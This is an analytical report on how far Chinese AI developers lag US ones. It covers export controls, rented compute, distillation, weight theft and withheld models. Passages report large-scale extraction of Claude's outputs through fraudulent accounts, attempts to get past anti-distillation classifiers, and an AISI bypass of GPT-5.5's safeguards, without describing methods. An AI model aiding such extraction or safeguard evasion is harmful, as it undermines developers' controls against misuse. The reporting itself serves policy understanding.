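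Chinese companies buy some of the chips legally. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying the H200, to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, meant for games and design work, that fell just within the American export limits.

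Other chips are smuggled in. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement can work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting has been the largest source of compute, and it was legal until November 2026. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

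### What the new limits on rented chips change

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use controlled chips to give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. This threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

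Without a licence, a Chinese company can rent computing power equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but would need 37 years for Grok 3. The limit therefore allows small experiments but is far too low for training a frontier model.

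Data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. The effect will depend on how many licences the bureau grants.

The Business Times first reported delays, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had also been in force for only a week, so the delay is poor evidence of its effect. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

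Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its chips and prefers foreign suppliers. It expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. A model that launched five months behind the frontier would be 11 months behind just before its successor appears if Moonshot releases every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases once a year. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the lag.

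Chip restrictions widen the forward-looking gap immediately but the backward-looking gap only gradually. Suppose R is 10 and the leader's effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, but restrictions cut the follower's growth from 15-fold to sixfold. The forward-looking gap rises at once from 10 months to 15, while the backward-looking gap starts at 10 months and takes a year to reach 14. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, so they would be slow to show the effect of a successful restriction.

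### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Huawei's best chip did about a third as many operations a second as Nvidia's B200 and moved data to and from memory at 40% of the speed. They thought Chinese chips might match Western ones on memory speed within a generation if past trends continued, but warned that export controls on memory could prevent it.

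According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's Rubin has between 19 and 22. Nvidia's bandwidth has gone from 2.5 times Huawei's to about 5 times.

Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but it first has to get them made. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's main manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Huawei's software is another obstacle, since developers complain that it crashes often and has poor documentation. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after it failed to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

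Production is nonetheless growing quickly. Chan told Congress that Chinese chips had 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more of it before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers were aiming for a fivefold increase in advanced chip production within two years. American controls gave them much of the incentive to expand. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

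### What happens when AI speeds up its owner's research

A leader has better models than its followers and more chips to run them on, so it can get more help from AI in its own research. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

METR estimates that a new Anthropic model makes the company's research about 1.9 times as fast, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. Suppose g = 15 because compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, and only the leader's algorithmic progress speeds up. The leader's algorithms then improve by a factor of 3^1.9, or about 8, each year, and its g rises to 40. After one year, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to 27-fold.

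The follower now needs almost 15 months to reach the leader's level, up from 10. But its backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is still under 11 months because the leader passed through the levels in between so quickly.

This example probably exaggerates the effect. Followers also have AI assistants, even if older ones, and the leader's new methods leak. A shortage of compute for experiments would also slow AI systems doing research, as it slows human researchers. But leaks help less if the leader finds new methods faster than followers can test them.

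### Forecasts in both directions

Most forecasters who start from compute expect China's lag to stay the same or grow over the next few years. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029, and quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying it may be widening. Chan, interviewed by VOA after the November rule, expected it to widen in the near term. Anthropic also names compute as the main limit on Chinese laboratories, but it competes with them and favours stricter controls. AI Futures Project predicted a steady lag of 3–6 months through 2028. The formula gives lags that short only if China pools its chips, which it has not done, so the upper end of that range looks more likely than the lower.

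The main evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from recent test results. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the US and China at a record low of 6% in July 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, and credited leaner Chinese methods. But a percentage gap is weak evidence of the lag in months, and those results predate the limits on rented chips.

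Chinese-made chips are a better reason to expect a shorter lag, but they would take longer to have an effect. Blablová and Rahman expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of this decade. AI Futures Project thinks that with weak enforcement of the controls, China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It thinks strict enforcement could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s.

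An earlier sign will come in 2027, which Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described to VOA as "a critical year". Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems for training large models. If those systems can run reliably for months at a time, the American rules will have much less effect on the lag.

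## What do followers gain from the leader's own models?

A company that is short of chips can send questions to Claude or ChatGPT and train its own model on the answers. It doesn't need the leader's weights, and the leader has already paid for the most expensive part of the work.

Developers routinely distil their own models, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation adversarial when outsiders use it to copy a model's capabilities without permission. It warns that the copy may lack the original's safety measures.

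### How a model learns from another model's answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every possible next token a probability. In distillation proper, the student model learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text, which is why Epoch AI calls the popular use of the word inaccurate. The follower collects questions and the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict each answer token by token. Training reduces this quantity:

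loss = −Σ ln p(teacher's next token | the question and the answer so far)

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher generated. A token the student assigned 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it assigned 90% adds only 0.1.

Reinforcement learning is much slower than learning from a teacher model's answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, it has to write about a thousand answers to earn one reward. A teacher that can already solve the problem supplies a worked answer, and the student learns something from every token. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Followers therefore have more to gain than before from training on a leader's answers instead.

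The most valuable thing to collect is the teacher model's reasoning, the long working-out that comes before an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other uses of a stronger model, such as writing new practice problems, cleaning a training set, or grading the student model's attempts. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a large piece of software still works after translation into another programming language.

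Some researchers openly describe training models on a leader's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

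Mathematics and programming transfer well because a good answer shows the method, which the student model can learn from many examples. Facts transfer less well because the student has to store each one, and a small model can store fewer. Long tasks are hard because the student has to recover from its own mistakes, while the teacher's transcripts show only how the teacher recovered from different ones.

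Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that followers still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own if they want models that reason well in many settings. That requires compute and a large supply of practice tasks. The leader's model can write some of those tasks and grade the follower model's attempts, so a follower doing its own reinforcement learning may still depend on the leader.

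### What the DeepSeek-R1 distillations show

In the clearest public experiment, DeepSeek used its R1 model to write about 800,000 examples and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
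| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 uses only a fraction of its 671 billion parameters for each token.)

The largest student's score on AIME, the harder of the two mathematics tests, was 91% of R1's. The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, the smallest student scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

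Guo and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples from R1. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0% on AIME. The same starting model scored 72.6% after training on R1's examples. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model was cheaper and produced better results than reinforcement learning alone.

Distillation doesn't replace most of the compute behind a model. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1. Epoch AI puts the distillation data at around 4 billion tokens, so even several passes through it would have needed less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba used. DeepSeek needed so little because it started from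 a model that Alibaba had already trained.

Another way to measure the saving is by how much more pretraining a model without a teacher would need to get the same score. Epoch AI estimates that it would need several times as much for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of benchmark.

Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that depend on remembering facts. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower come close to the broad abilities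 of frontier models with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

### How the Institute for Progress gets to six and a half months

The Institute for Progress has converted this kind of evidence into months. ChinaTalk describes the calculation, which goes like this:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
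2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put China about 13 months behind.
3. Distillation, calibrated on evidence such as the R1 experiments, wins back about 6.5 of those months.
4. China should therefore be about 6.5 months behind, which is what 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives as the measured lag.

If a factor of 16 in compute corresponds to 13 months, each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months. The estimate therefore assumes that distillation makes a follower's compute four times as effective. If distillation only doubled its effectiveness, China would be almost ten months behind, and if it made compute eight times as effective, China would be just over three months behind.

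The third step is the weakest. DeepSeek taught small models using its own larger model, whose complete reasoning it could read, and published scores on tests that suit distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is many times larger than those small models, and Moonshot doesn't own Claude, so the saving could be quite different for K3.

The American companies' spending gives a rough check. If they use slightly more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, a follower that skipped all of it and saved nothing else would need slightly less than half as much compute. That is worth three or four months. To reduce the compute needed by a factor of four, distillation would also have to save compute on pretraining or research experiments. It probably saves some on both, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

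The calculation also attributes the whole difference between the predicted and measured lags to distillation. For that to be right, copied methods and Chinese engineering would have to contribute nothing, or some inefficiency would have to cancel out their contribution. ChinaTalk estimates that the measured lag misses another two months of the American lead, because American companies hold models before releasing them. If the true lag is nine months and compute predicts 13, all forms of fast-following together save only about four months.

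Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, similarly thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. So the benefit is probably between three and seven months. Anthropic claims that America could secure a lead of 12–24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The upper end of that range is harder to support, because a 24-month lead needs a compute advantage of about 170 to one on the Institute for Progress's assumptions.

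A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark patterns don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because they learned from American models' answers or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

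ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may provide better evidence. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. *The Imitation Trap*, an essay in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, gives two reported reasons. One was to avoid angering the White House. The other was that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. If its models fall several months further behind those of Chinese rivals with less money, that will be a fairly direct measure of how much distillation helps.

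### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's output. It said it had traced some of the traffic to particular DeepSeek researchers and to senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

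Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, gives far larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused companies, including Xiaomi, SenseTime and those in the table.

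| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million, June–July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |

The four September figures add up to about 190 million, or twelve times the February total. All of them are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders can't inspect its records. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and wants Congress to act against them. American agencies have made a similar accusation. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies on 8 September and said they had been mining American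 models since 2024.

The number of exchanges may also overstate the number of training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. The companies may have sent some of these requests mainly to give customers better answers, although either company could also have kept the answers for training.

Even so, the amounts are large enough to matter. Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150–400 billion tokens. A third of that would be 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data (about 6.4 billion tokens), though CNAS overstates the difference as orders of magnitude. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.4–3.8 billion tokens, while MiniMax's come to more than 100 billion. DeepSeek could hardly have built its early success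 on the exchanges Anthropic reported.

Price would not have been much of an obstacle. Exame puts Claude Fable, Anthropic's most expensive public line, at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the 4 billion tokens that were enough for the R1 distillations would cost $200,000.

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three had replied to the February claims when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba didn't answer questions from the state-run Global Times about the June letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected similar accusations from American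 officials as having no basis in fact or law.

Most of the other replies defend distillation in general. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique, which is true but doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the American companies regard the campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, which makes the dispute a matter of contract. The US government has gone further and threatened sanctions where distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property.

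The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text those models wrote, and a developer can collect it by accident.

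### Whether the defences of October 2026 will last

On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90–99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes restrictions on moving Claude's reasoning between accounts, and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic also bans or limits persistent offenders and charges them for the requests it blocks. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says that fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests set off the system.

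OpenAI has made similar changes. It says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5–7% of its revenue by taking these measures, so the company evidently takes the problem seriously. But Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

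A follower's gain is unlikely to shrink in proportion to its data, so a 90% cut may also matter less than it sounds. Cutting all the exchanges reported in September by 90% would have left 19 million, more than the entire February total. A 99% cut would have left about 2 million, still more than twice the number of examples in the R1 distillations. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning tokens, not exchanges.

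Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, the reasoning is nearly everything a follower's model could learn from. When Claude writes software, the customer still has to see the code and many of the actions Claude took. ChinaTalk notes that a follower can test that code, keep what works, and then do its own reinforcement learning. Most of MiniMax's February traffic also went to programming, the skill most useful for building the next model.

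Zhipu's campaign hints that stronger protection on a model can limit what followers gain from it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first targeted the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, found the defences too hard to get past, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities roughly matched those of the best closed models of January or February, and Opus 4.6 came out in February. This is what one would expect if followers inherit the level of whichever model they can learn from, but it is only one case, and Zhipu also drew on the newer Opus 4.8.

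The effect on released models will take time to appear, because the companies still have everything they collected before October. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the loss of visible reasoning. Chinese developers can also distil from one another, so one company that gets access to the leader's models can supply the rest.

### Second-hand data, hiring and published methods

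Even without access to Claude, a follower would save money by coming second. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to check the results. One might contain broken software and the tests it must pass. Leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments and specialised datasets, and ChinaTalk says the suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A laboratory that buys the same material for a tenth of the price can get the same training from it and spend the difference on chips.

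China's own industry for making such material is underdeveloped, according to CNAS, so cheap foreign environments are probably worth more to Chinese companies than to American followers. But these environments save money more than compute, so they help a company that is short of money more than one that can't get chips at any price.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including what failed, which companies almost never publish. China learns less this way because most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, as Epoch AI notes. According to 80,000 Hours, over half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degrees at Chinese universities, and a growing share of these graduates now stay in China. That gives Chinese companies more skilled people but fewer who have worked in an American laboratory.

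Followers can re-create a good deal from published work. The leader's products also show which problems are worth working on. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be building self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

### How theft could cut the lag to almost nothing

All the channels above involve some delay, and distillation works only on models that a follower can query. A thief who copies the weights matches the leader's capabilities immediately, even if the leader has never released the model. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the compressed weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 in just over three hours.

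In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might steal a model. They proposed five security levels, the highest of which should stop most operations by the most capable states, and said reaching that level would take much more investment over several years.

Weights have leaked before without any state being involved. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. In both cases the company had already given outsiders the weights, which a company can avoid by keeping its model on its own servers.

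A follower that stole the leader's weights would have one model but not the ability to build the next. It would need chips to run the model, and if it learned nothing else, it would be six months behind once the leader had made another six months of progress. But it could read all the model's reasoning, see every output probability and ask as many questions as its chips allowed, so it could distil the model far more thoroughly than any customer could. It could also use the model for its own research, which might help it more than distillation if the model was good enough to speed that research up.

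A follower could also steal a leader's methods. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Files like these, or a leader's notes on which training methods work, could spare a follower many of the experiments that consume most of its compute. The follower would still have to do its own training run, so it would still be at least a few months behind.

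## What happened when developers withheld a model?

Withholding a model also keeps followers from distilling it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Each time, another developer built a comparable model within seven months. Comparable models with downloadable weights took longer, and nobody had clearly released one comparable to Mythos Preview by the beginning of December 2026.

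### GPT-2: two students and $50,000 of computing

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam. It published a paper describing the model but released only the smallest version (124 million parameters) and withheld the training data. It released larger versions in May (355 million) and on 20 August (774 million), and the full model on 5 November.

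OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped that releasing the model in stages would limit how many did so early on and give people time to discuss the risks.

On 22 August, two days after the 774-million-parameter release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computing. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the pair wanted to show that such work didn't require a rich, elite laboratory.

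The students started from the code of Grover, a model that other academics had built to write and detect fake news. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept almost all of Grover's settings. The data took more work, because OpenAI had said that its text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, but had said little about how it cleaned that text. The students tried several times to get details from GPT-2's developers and failed. They collected Reddit links with more than three up-votes, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and Wikipedia. They could use OpenAI's program for splitting text into tokens, because OpenAI had published it with the smaller versions of GPT-2.

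Gokaslan and colleagues found that their copy's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the test sets. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which isn't quite the same as how well it deceives a reader.

The public copy appeared 6.2 months after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI released the original 2.5 months after that. Other groups had been faster. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Some followers evidently shared OpenAI's caution, or at least went along with it, so a public copy took longer to appear than a private one. Some were also still struggling with the tools. *Replicating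 GPT2–1.5B*, an account of a separate attempt, sharply criticizes Google's documentation and error messages.

OpenAI and several universities used the nine months to study misuse. In November OpenAI reported that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so since August it had been withholding only a slightly more convincing model. It also published a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

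OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay worked or that the danger was small. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, has since reconsidered the episode. He says it is hard to judge how severe an imagined future risk will be, which is a big problem for anyone who uses such risks to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

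### GPT-3: seven months for DeepMind, two years for Meta

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020, but did not release the weights. From June, selected customers could use the model through OpenAI's service, and in November 2021 the company dropped the waiting list. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement for commercial reasons and because it could cut off people who misused the model. But the paper described the architecture and training settings in detail, so other companies knew most of what they needed to build something similar.

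Ben Cottier compared GPT-3 with eight similar models and consulted about 30 experts for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which covers research up to the autumn of 2022. Many of the figures are rough, sometimes with a tenfold range, and the study generalises from a few cases in one field.

The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, which Google's sister company DeepMind had in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published about four months earlier than it did, so it probably had GPT-3 at least 11 months before DeepMind had Gopher. DeepMind didn't disclose Gopher for a year, so until December 2021 outsiders could have believed that DeepMind was more than 18 months behind.

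Meta was the first company to deliberately replicate GPT-3. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper, and the model scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands could get access.

That still wasn't strictly an open-weight model. Cottier was 90% confident that by mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the paper, nobody had released a model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. The closest was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai. It was probably better than GPT-3, but it also required an application.

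Copying GPT-3 cost Meta much less than inventing it had cost OpenAI, as Cottier's estimates show:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (range 5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The first figure for GPT-3 is well above others' estimate of $4.6 million, though the bottom of the range is close to it. Part of the saving came from better chips, since Nvidia's A100, which Meta used, can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Another part came from software and know-how that other researchers had published in the meantime.

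### What slowed the copies of GPT-3, and how much publication helped

Compute was the biggest obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimates that in a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. The next obstacle was expertise, though developers could make up for having less of it with more compute, and vice versa. With about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3, because it would have meant getting nearly everything right the first time. With about $10 million, a team of four people with two years' experience between them could have made some mistakes and still succeeded.

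Two master's students could not have raised either sum. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group or government laboratory had built such a model on its own in the two years after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried, but the largest model it built had 20 billion parameters.

For its attempt, EleutherAI copied GPT-3's training settings from the paper, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month. The lack of published training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a ready-made dataset by about four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks. In general, knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved a follower about 8% of the compute.

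These details hardly mattered to Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, data and engineers. But until GPT-3 was publicised, they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve with size. Cottier ranks this publicity as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools.

Cottier guesses that if OpenAI hadn't published its results, nobody else would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it for another six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. If DeepMind had then needed the same seven months to build Gopher, it would have finished about 13 months after OpenAI's paper. On these rough figures, publication cut the lag nearly in half.

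Controlling access also let OpenAI see how people used the model. It reported in 2022 that the misuse it had found included spam for dubious medical products. Customers could not remove OpenAI's monitoring, whereas anyone with a copy of the weights could have run the model without it. By the time researchers could get Meta's weights, OpenAI had spent almost two years observing how people used and misused its own model.

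### Claude Mythos Preview: a rival in 16 days

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Twelve large technology partners joined at launch, and Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organisations. It later added about 150, in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

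Anthropic withheld the model because it was skilled at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

Outsiders learned much less about Mythos Preview than they had about GPT-3. Anthropic published test results but not the model's size or training details. Independent tests confirmed a large advance. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of turning flaws into working attacks, and found the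 model about seven months ahead of the trend.

Only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A rival might have needed seven months, so OpenAI must have been working on the model long before the announcement. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that is practically the same result as Mythos Preview's three successes.

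OpenAI also sold its model to the public, with safeguards against criminal use. UK AISI's testers found a way around those safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview may have given defenders a head start of little more than two weeks over skilled attackers.

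Anthropic was ahead again by May. UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system that GPT-5.5 had failed to complete.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training, and estimates that the two have nearly the same general capability. So from June, Anthropic was mainly withholding unrestricted use of such a model for hacking. It made the same distinction in November between Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Mythos Preview itself was still not on general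 release in mid-November.

### Had a Chinese or open-weight model caught up by December 2026?

The first claims that another model had matched Mythos came in June. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which security researchers said Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding. The same researchers said it trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in other areas, which the headline omitted.

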